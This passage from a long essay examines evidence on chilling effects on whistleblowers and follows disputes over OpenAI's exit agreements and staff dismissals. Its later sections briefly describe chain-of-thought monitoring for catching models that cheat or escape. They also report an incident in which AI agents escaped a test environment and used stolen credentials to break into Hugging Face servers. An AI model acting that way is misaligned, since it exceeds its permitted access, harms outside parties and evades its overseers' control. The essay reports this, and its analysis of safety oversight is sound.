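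In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, began contacting universities about researchers who had not disclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the publicly known cases involved 214 scientists, and 90 percent of the cases concerned China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 US life scientists who had previously written papers with colleagues in China to 78,086 who had collaborated only with people in other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group's publications fell by 2.1 percent relative to the second group's, and citations of its work fell by 10.1 percent.

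The NIH investigated only a few hundred people, so an effect across a group of 35,000 is what we would expect if the cases had frightened others. But fear was not the only cause. In interviews, 12 scientists described lost funding and a shortage of students and collaborators from China, as well as reluctance to start new projects with people there. The pandemic makes the later figures harder to interpret, although the decline had begun in 2019.

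### Fear of profiling and fear of paperwork

In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 445 respondents intended to avoid federal grants. Of these, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66 percent worried that working with Chinese researchers or institutions would put them under suspicion, so at least half gave both reasons.

The two fears are also hard to separate in principle, because a scientist has more reason to fear making a mistake on a form after seeing prosecutors look for such mistakes among colleagues of the same ancestry. A comparison with other scientists who fill in the same forms would show how much of the fear came from the paperwork alone, but Xie and colleagues limited their analysis to scientists of Chinese descent. Jia and colleagues partly address this by comparing scientists who had worked with China. They found larger losses for those with Asian family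 names, which suggests that profiling, or fear of it, added to the effect of the rules.

These findings are only loosely relevant to whether AI lab staff would report safety findings. The scientists feared punishment for not disclosing enough to the government, whereas an employee with a dangerous finding fears punishment for sharing it with outsiders. The studies also covered grants, collaboration and emigration, but not whether anyone had kept quiet about a hazard.

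### Federal employees who saw wrongdoing

The best survey evidence on whistleblowing is the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), which compares answers from 13,432 federal employees in 1992 with answers from about 42,000 in 2010. The Board drew random samples, and 58 percent of those it contacted in 2010 replied. The 2010 survey began in July, three months after Drake's indictment.

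Among employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year, 35 percent said they had not reported it, down from 40 percent in 1992. This is some evidence against a government-wide chilling effect, but it is poor evidence about the effect of Drake's case, because most of the 12 months employees were describing came before his indictment. The Board's list of participating agencies also does not name the NSA or any other intelligence agency, where the case would presumably have caused the most alarm.

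About 36 percent of the employees who reported something and were identified said that managers had punished or threatened them, almost the same share as in 1992.

The Board also asked all employees what would influence whether they reported wrongdoing. Of these, 74 percent were concerned about lacking proof, 58 percent worried that the matter might not amount to fraud, waste, abuse, unlawful behaviour or a danger, and 54 percent thought nothing would be done. Only 37 percent gave much weight to the possibility of suspension, demotion or dismissal. In a separate question, 97 percent said it would matter if the activity might endanger people's lives, the highest share for any factor.

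The Board concluded that personal consequences matter less to employees than whether a report would achieve anything. But people may play down their own fear when the question is hypothetical. Employees who worry about whether a problem is serious enough are also partly worrying about legal protection, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only certain kinds of wrongdoing. An employee unsure whether a fault counts as a "substantial and specific danger" is also unsure whether the agency can legally punish them for mentioning it.

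Later surveys show no steady trend. According to Whistleblower Network News, the share of employees who perceived reprisals for whistleblowing rose from 8.1 percent in 2010 to 14.3 percent in 2016. Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) reports that by 2021 employees perceived banned personnel practices in general less often than before. The Board warned that perceptions cannot establish "what actually happened".

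John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, has alleged that the office revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department after Drake had helped it. If that is true, other employees would have good reason to distrust a channel that the law encourages them to use. But this is one official's allegation about one case, and it cannot show how many people stopped using the channel.

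### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 news organisations began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about the agency's surveillance of the internet. Penney studied whether people then became less willing to read Wikipedia articles on subjects that might attract official attention, such as terrorist groups. Reading these articles was legal, and nobody had threatened to prosecute their readers, so a fall in readership would be close to a pure chilling effect.

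Penney used an interrupted time series, which establishes the trend before an event and tests whether the level or direction changes afterwards. He found an immediate, statistically significant fall in traffic, followed by a change in the long-term trend. *Chilling Effects* (2016), from Citizen Lab, the research institute where Penney was a fellow, put the fall at nearly 30 percent, while Common Dreams' *Snowden Revelations Led to 'Chilling Effect' on Pursuit of Knowledge* (2016) reported 20 percent. Penney analysed the traffic both with and without a statistical model, which may explain the difference.

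Page views don't show why someone did not visit a page. Some readers may have looked up the same subjects elsewhere. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and Penney had to deal with unusual spikes caused by war, although he also compared the articles with other groups of pages.

### Employee reviews after states limited secrecy agreements

For employees of private companies, a contract is usually a more immediate threat than prosecution. New laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois, which took effect between January 2019 and January 2020, stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law was the broadest, while New Jersey's covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. Companies could still protect their trade secrets.

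In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) used these laws as a natural experiment. They analysed about 3.9 million reviews posted from January 2015 to June 2021 on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers anonymously. They compared industries where such agreements were common with industries where they were rarer, then checked whether the gap changed more in the three states than in the rest of the country. This design removes the effect of changes across a whole state or a whole industry.

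In an industry where 60 percent of workers had signed an agreement, which is about average, ratings fell by roughly 0.16 stars on a five-star scale, or about 5 percent. The "cons" section of the reviews became 8 percent longer, while the "pros" section did not grow. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22 percent. Reviewers also became 20 percent less likely to conceal details about themselves, such as a job title. Worsening workplaces could explain the extra criticism, but they would not obviously make reviewers more open about who they were.

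The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the version of the study published this year, in which the effects are slightly larger. Ratings fell by about 6 percent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent.

It is less clear how much of this came from the change in contract law. Legislators passed these laws in response to the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, when the press was writing a lot about secrecy agreements. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20 to 30 percent of the effects on ratings and concealment to that attention. The laws also protected workers against retaliation, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the agreements. Because it relied on industry averages, it did not establish whether any individual reviewer had signed a secrecy agreement.

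But Glassdoor's anonymity probably made the effect smaller. Workers who could already complain without giving their names had less to gain from the new laws than those who wanted to speak openly.

### Silence or displacement

People who are afraid to use one channel may use another, so a researcher who studies only the first channel could wrongly conclude that they stayed silent.

Snowden may be the most famous person whom Drake's prosecution influenced. He has argued that harsh treatment of people like Drake only makes later leaks larger and more skilful. On this view, the prosecution helped persuade him to bypass official channels rather than deterring him from disclosing. But Snowden gave this explanation after the event, and any employees whom the prosecution frightened into silence have had no reason to give interviews.

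Displacement also happens on a smaller scale. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) describes an Amazon employee who wrote about discrimination on Reddit in 2017. The employee felt safe there because the site was anonymous, but thought Amazon would have fired anyone who broke a non-disclosure agreement by going to the media.

After the state laws weakened secrecy agreements, disclosure rose in several channels at once. Sockin and colleagues found more negative reviews and evidence of more complaints to two federal agencies. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that whistleblowers prompted more federal safety inspections in states that restricted the agreements. If the agreements had only moved complaints from one channel to another, disclosure should have risen in some channels and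 fallen in others.

Holstead and colleagues found the same pattern in the press. They compared companies headquartered in the three states with companies elsewhere from 2018 to 2021. After the laws, the companies in the three states received more coverage from the business press, and more of the articles cited employees or anonymous sources. The increase was in negative stories about subjects other than finance, especially legal issues, and it came from companies with large workforces, where a source is harder to identify.

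Together, these results suggest that the agreements had kept some information out of every channel. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had followed the same workers over time. The same person might have written a review, called an inspector and spoken to a reporter about one grievance, and #MeToo could have encouraged all three.

There is little sign that federal employees who avoid official channels go to the press instead. In the Board's 2010 survey, 0.6 percent of employees who had seen wrongdoing told the news media, up from 0.2 percent in 1992, while 35 percent told nobody. Employees trusted the media less than any other outlet in the survey to keep their identity secret. However, these percentages understate how much it can matter when employees do go to the press instead, because a single leak can contain thousands of documents.

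Recent figures also show that people may report more even as their protection weakens. *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle* (June 2025), from PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, cited official data showing a sharp rise in both disclosures and complaints of retaliation. Over the same period, the White House had removed the heads of the bodies meant to protect whistleblowers. Fear of retaliation evidently did not stop these employees from reporting, although upheaval in government may also have given them more to report.

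PEER linked an earlier decline in filings partly to delay. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide cases, and 3,793 cases piled up. Some employees may have decided not to complain because they expected no answer. The group also noted that more people were working from home, where they had fewer chances to see wrongdoing.

Even when a warning gets out another way, such as anonymously, it may lose some of its value. According to the Upjohn Institute, job seekers find reviews more credible when the writers reveal more about themselves. The loss could be greater for a warning about a technical fault, because an inspector who gets an unsigned note that a ship's radar fails in rain cannot ask the writer how heavy the rain has to be.

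## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Aschenbrenner dismissal in 2024

The state laws that Sockin and colleagues studied stopped employers from using secrecy agreements to hide unlawful conduct, but still let them ask for silence about legal conduct. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says the agreement was broad enough to cover criticism based on publicly known facts.

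### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs, over time. Even vested equity was hard to sell. One former employee, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, wrote that chances to sell came intermittently and that OpenAI had not let them donate their equity or give it to a colleague. Employees could therefore leave with much of their wealth in an asset that OpenAI largely controlled.

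Departing employees received termination papers containing the non-disparagement promise, which lasted for life. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity. The agreement was also secret. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who revealed the terms on 17 May 2024: "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it."

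In two cases Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One former employee declined the first version and took legal advice. OpenAI then stopped warning that it could cancel his equity and instead told him it could prevent him from selling it. Piper wrote that most former employees gave in.

More than 500 people may have signed the exit agreements, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The case study traces the threat to equity back to 2017. But a commenter on the LessWrong post said the threat applied only to people employed after 2019. The commenter had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still only a non-profit, and had no equity to lose.

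### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would develop AI responsibly. He later wrote that he was told he would lose his vested equity in 60 days unless he signed the exit agreement. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company was worth more than the equity.

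Kokotajlo's equity, which news organisations valued at roughly $1.7 million to $2 million, made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He risked losing it to keep the right to speak about OpenAI, though he said in May that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say.

By refusing the exit agreement, he kept only the right to express opinions and to discuss information that was not confidential. A confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing confidential information he had learned at work.

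### OpenAI's retreat in May 2024

The day after Piper's first report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Vox then obtained documents containing the equity terms, which Altman and other executives had signed. Altman could have approved the papers without reading the clause, but as chief executive he had good reason to read terms that could cost former staff millions.

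On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and to release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A provision was mutual if OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

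The terms of release varied. Some former employees received a message saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while OpenAI released others only from particular clauses. One person realised that they still could not mention their release, because the original agreement remained secret, and had to ask the company for permission. Another pointed out that their agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal status of an e-mail was unclear.

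AIWI counted only five people who had publicly confirmed their release. Piper, commenting on the LessWrong post, was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had withdrawn most of the agreements. Around half a dozen former employees Piper already knew had all been released. Apart from people with mutual agreements, Piper had heard from nobody who had signed after 2019 and was still bound. People who signed earlier sometimes had to ask to be released. Piper's account is better evidence than the count of public statements, since most people had no reason to announce their release.

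According to Altman, OpenAI never carried out its threat, yet most people signed. It is harder to know what they would have said otherwise. One signatory had sold their equity to avoid a conflict of interest with work at METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. They wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They thought confidentiality agreements did more to suppress criticism, because most serious criticism draws on what someone saw inside the company. They also mentioned informal pressure, such as a lab becoming less willing to collaborate. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that ending the non-disparagement agreements removed only some of the restraints on criticism.

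Anthropic, a rival AI developer founded by former OpenAI staff, had also included non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. One of its founders wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce existing ones.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

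The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, reproduced the letter's four requests to AI companies:

- Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not retaliate for such criticism by blocking vested economic benefits.
- Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
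- Support open criticism, including to the public, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request was the most contentious. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an anonymous process first if an adequate one existed. Until such a process existed, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

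Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that this would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could be dangerous. He thought a narrower request, close to the third one and limited to discussing risks without confidential material, would have been enough. Achiam also argued that lab employees had always been free to voice worries about AI in public as long as they kept the company's secrets. His argument leaves out the exit agreements, which forbade former employees from criticising the company even if they revealed nothing confidential.

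Achiam's objection to the fourth request is harder to answer. Somebody has to decide whether the internal process has failed, and under the letter's terms that would usually be the employee. The employee may not know everything behind a decision, as the official who dismissed the air marshal Robert MacLean pointed out. But if the company decides, it can always find that its own process worked.

OpenAI responded that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*.

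### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lawyers alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up the payments that the law offers whistleblowers.

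Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI has denied its policy was ever meant to prevent disclosures to regulators. The allegations about regulators were more serious than a complaint about lost freedom to criticise, and more disputed.

Two years later, the SEC has taken no publicly known action against OpenAI. That does not show it cleared the company, because the SEC does not comment on whether it has received a whistleblower's submission, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*. The agency still enforces the rule, and in May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that made former staff give up whistleblower payments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

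The complaint had more visible effects in Congress. Five senators wrote to Altman in July 2024 asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any penalties for raising concerns. The following month, Senator Chuck Grassley asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. A reliable answer would have helped show how the agreements worked in practice. Grassley later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

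### Leopold Aschenbrenner's account

In April 2024, the month Kokotajlo resigned, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo of *The Information* broke the story but could not establish what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

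The dispute began with a memo Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023 about OpenAI's security, which he considered far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. He showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, and most told him it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. According to Aschenbrenner, the board then pressed the leadership about security, and the leadership was unhappy about it. The human resources department gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

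The alleged leak involved a different document. Aschenbrenner had written down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. He shared them with three outside researchers for feedback. He said he first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. He also said staff often shared safety ideas this way.

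Aschenbrenner said that when he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to one line, which gave 2027–2028 as the planning date for AGI and mentioned the lack of any timelines for preparedness. He thought this could hardly be secret, since OpenAI had publicly announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team. His argument is stronger for the date than for the missing timelines, because a company can announce a target date and still want to keep private that it has set no timetable for its safety preparations.

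Aschenbrenner said that before he was fired, a company lawyer asked him about his views on AGI and government involvement, and whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI. The lawyer also asked what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. Aschenbrenner had declined to sign a letter from employees calling on the board to resign. He said the company's further reasons for dismissing him were that he had not been forthcoming about who had received the planning document and that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He replied that he had forgotten who had received the document, which was more than six months old and which he had shared openly from his work account.

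Aschenbrenner's first equity had not quite vested when OpenAI dismissed him. The company offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused. Unlike Kokotajlo, he was being offered something he had not yet earned. Offering a former employee money for silence puts less pressure on them than threatening to take back earlier pay, although the dismissal had also taken away Aschenbrenner's chance to earn the equity by staying.

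### OpenAI's version, and what remains unverified

According to NDTV, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised internally and with the board were not the reason for his dismissal. The spokesperson added that OpenAI shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

The two versions are closer than they first appear. In Aschenbrenner's account, the memo was only part of the reason OpenAI fired him. He said the company told him it would only have warned him this time if not for the security memo, and he explained that this meant the warning he had already received over it. An employer that punishes a second offence more harshly could call that offence the reason for the dismissal. But if his account is accurate, he would have kept his job if he had not written to the board, and OpenAI's denial would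 be misleading.

Almost all the detail comes from Aschenbrenner, including the explanation he attributes to OpenAI. Neither the planning document nor the formal warning is public, so outsiders cannot check what he removed or why the company punished him. He said a few dozen former colleagues thought the dismissal unreasonable, but he did not name them, and they may have heard only his side. Thezvi called the leak allegation "at best a pretext" if Aschenbrenner's statements were true and complete, which nobody has established. Aschenbrenner conceded that he could have been more diplomatic and said it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to part with him over their disagreements.

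MacLean could challenge his dismissal before an independent board. But most OpenAI staff are employed at will, according to Transformer, so the company can generally dismiss them without proving a good reason.

### What OpenAI's rules now allow

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024 and published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. In that version, OpenAI (2024) treated a safety problem as possible misconduct if it broke a law or company policy. Staff were to take concerns about lawful decisions, such as a product launch, to the team in charge. In the current version, dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gives safety concerns their own category and no longer requires them to involve a broken law or policy.

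| Question | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where can staff take a safety concern that involves no broken rule? | To the team responsible for the subject | Also to the Compliance team, which can refer it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee |
| Which outside bodies can they tell? | Agencies that enforce laws or regulations | Those agencies, Congress, and other government bodies authorised to receive reports, all without telling OpenAI first |
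| What does the policy list as a violation? | "Leaks", under security | "Unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" |
| Does it protect going to the press? | It makes no such provision | Only in the European Union, in limited circumstances |

The policy names California's attorney general as someone to whom staff can report "potentially catastrophic safety issues". According to the policy, the law in the EU may protect public disclosure if earlier reports led to no appropriate action, if the public faces imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. OpenAI makes no equivalent promise to American staff.

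The policy does not define confidential information. In an accompanying post, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes "between raising concerns and revealing company trade secrets". The company says that, given the technology's implications for US national security, confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making.

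That distinction is hard to apply to a safety finding. If a tester discovers that a certain kind of prompt defeats a model's safeguards against helping to build biological weapons, the result is a safety concern, but OpenAI might also regard it as a trade secret. Under the policy, the tester could send it to the attorney general without asking anyone, but would need authorisation to send it to an outside researcher, even one who might help to fix the fault.

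The reference to national security has some basis. Stolen model weights could help a foreign government, as Aschenbrenner warned in his memo, and details of a failed safeguard could help a criminal. The argument is much weaker for a line about planning dates. A company also cannot turn its trade secrets into national defense information by mentioning national security in a post. The decision in Heine's case depended on whether the armed services had tried to keep the facts secret.

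Aschenbrenner's two disclosures would probably be treated differently from each other under the present rules. The policy forbids retaliation for good-faith concerns, which should cover a memo about weak security, although its examples of reporting channels don't include writing directly to board members. The three outside researchers who received his other document were not a government authority, so he would still have to show that OpenAI had authorised him to share it, or that the custom he described amounted to permission.

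### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the value of a promise

Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments. According to AIWI, the reporting policy does not cover every violation of law or other misconduct, and Anthropic said it handled the rest under policies that were not yet public. In January 2026 OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, so outsiders could not make the same comparison for Google DeepMind.

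The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on whether their secrecy and non-disparagement agreements allow safety whistleblowing. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent it. OpenAI and Google each received 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies received zero because they had disclosed no such protection. The scores are based on companies' public statements and do not show how they treat employees who speak up.

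Employees may also be unable to enforce an internal policy in court. AIWI points out that employment contracts commonly preserve the company's discretion to dismiss people, regardless of its policies. It also cites research showing that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and infers that internal reporting may increase the risk. The figure alone does not support that inference, because most employees may report internally first, but it does show that people who use official channels can still face retaliation.

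OpenAI has met much of the first request in the "Right to Warn" letter, but it has not accepted the fourth, on sharing confidential information with the public. Its 2024 retreat also did not change the law. Bullock and Arnold noted in 2025 that any AI company, including OpenAI, could still propose equally broad agreements, and that even an unenforceable one might frighten people who could not afford a lawsuit. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that AI companies, including both OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets could get out.

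Disputes over which disclosures are legitimate continued under the revised policy. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI had dismissed three more employees by October 2026. The employees said OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information.

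## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026, and who has spoken since

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. In a letter published a week later, the three defended their conduct and wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI accused them of breaking its policies, not the law, so they did not face the prison terms that threatened Lee and Drake. But their claim of a chilling effect inside an AI company was unusually direct, and it can be compared with what other staff have done.

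### Three specialists in AI safety

Before they joined OpenAI, the three had started a position paper, with authors from several organisations, on chain-of-thought monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. A person or a second program can read that text and may catch a model planning to cheat on a task or escape from a test. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing and engineers keep building models that reason in text. The paper's title calls monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity".

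In their letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their careers. Korbak came to OpenAI from Anthropic, co-wrote its safety strategy and investigated why monitorability had fallen in the company's Astra models. Balesni, a founding member of the research group Apollo Research, worked on testing whether models behave as their makers intend. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, where she co-led the programme on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes Wang as a programme manager.

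Their work gave them knowledge that OpenAI would want to keep from competitors and that outside safety researchers would want to have.

### Korbak and the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and took information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had six days of access, and that critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time. METR published its findings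 on 26 August as a "brief independent investigation", according to a letter from Representative Casar's office.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. An outside organisation can examine a company's internal agents only if somebody at the company gives it normally private material, so Korbak must have had permission to tell METR some things. If he broke a rule, he may have gone beyond that permission, sent the material in the wrong way, or told somebody else. OpenAI did not say which in its public statements in October.

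Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation was "without precedent" and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while the work went on. They said Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time. If so, he had to apply changing rules to information nobody had needed to share before, which would explain how he and OpenAI could sincerely disagree about whether he had followed them.

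### OpenAI's stated grounds

OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also told the *Journal* they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" such information, Nolan reports. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations.

On 9 October, the morning after the letter appeared, OpenAI wrote on X that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company also described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI said its decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never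 dismissed an employee for raising concerns. It called the outcome deeply sad and praised the researchers for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

These statements are consistent with each other, but none identifies the policy, the information or the recipient. OpenAI may have good reasons for that, since describing a secret can give it away and employers often avoid discussing individual staff in public. But the company could publish the rules that applied in August and September. Readers could then compare its claim that the policies were clear with the researchers' claim that OpenAI was still writing them.

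OpenAI's denial also leaves much of the researchers' complaint unanswered. If the company dismissed Korbak because of how he talked to METR, it could truthfully say that it had not dismissed him for raising concerns. Korbak and colleagues wrote that, until their dismissal, staff could raise concerns and disagree openly. They were at least as worried about losing contact with outside experts. Balesni went further, writing on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He offered less evidence for this accusation about motive than for his account of his own conduct.

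### The reasons the three say OpenAI gave them

Korbak and Wang described their dismissals in social media posts, which Forlini quotes. Balesni's explanation appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three help AI whistleblowers and openly criticize OpenAI.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
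|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the rules as they stood |
| Balesni | "Speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's e-mail | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to end it when she asked; she opened a sensitive e-mail by accident and reported it within minutes |

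Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only orally. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Nearly all the detail about why OpenAI dismissed these employees comes from the employees themselves, as it did with Aschenbrenner in 2024.

Balesni was working on joint commitments for several AI companies to keep their models monitorable, so he had to talk to people outside OpenAI. Like Aschenbrenner, he says he removed sensitive details before sharing his material, which meant guessing what the company would later regard as secret. He had a stronger case than Aschenbrenner if, as he says, his managers and senior executives knew about the work. The reason he reports also does not refer to any particular secret. "Too much" suggests that OpenAI objected to how often he spoke to outsiders, although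 the company may have had more specific complaints that it did not share with him.

The reason Wang reports for her dismissal involved no outsider, although OpenAI is commonly described as having fired all three people for talking to an outside safety group. According to the letter, her inbox mixed the executive's e-mails with her own, without showing which inbox each was meant for, and she could not remove the access herself. Her account should be the easiest to check, because the IT department ought to have a record of her request and the executive would know when she reported the mistake. If both confirmed her account, dismissal would be a harsh response to one accidental click, unless OpenAI had found something else.

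Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the three have also denied ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with Korbak's job, because METR could hardly have investigated the incident without some confidential information. The researchers presumably mean that they shared nothing without permission. They were more careful in the letter, writing that they did not "believe" they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. That wording leaves open the possibility that they shared something OpenAI considered forbidden but they considered part of their work.

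### The leak, the memo and the phones

Other explanations circulated among OpenAI's staff. On 1 September *The Information* had published an article about concerns over a secret technique behind the Astra model. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had not leaked the information and did not know who had. They added that the article had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor. That is a plausible reason for them not to have leaked it, but it does not prove that they didn't.

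Some of the subject became public soon afterwards. In questions to OpenAI dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that the company had acknowledged Astra would be less monitorable. The office also asked about technical changes called "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", which are, broadly, designs in which a model repeats internal calculations instead of writing out each step of its reasoning. The details of how OpenAI had built the model could still have been secret, and a safety researcher would find it hard to discuss the fall in monitorability with outsiders without getting close to those details.

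There were also rumours that someone had shared a memo meant for the board. The three wrote that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer what they believed was a mistaken assumption.

Later in October, press reports gave the first details of how OpenAI had investigated. According to Constantin, the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal.

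Disappearing messages, like Drake's encrypted e-mail, are weak evidence of wrongdoing because people also use them for ordinary privacy. But if the messages no longer exist, OpenAI may be unable to prove that the researchers shared secrets, and the researchers may be unable to prove that they didn't.

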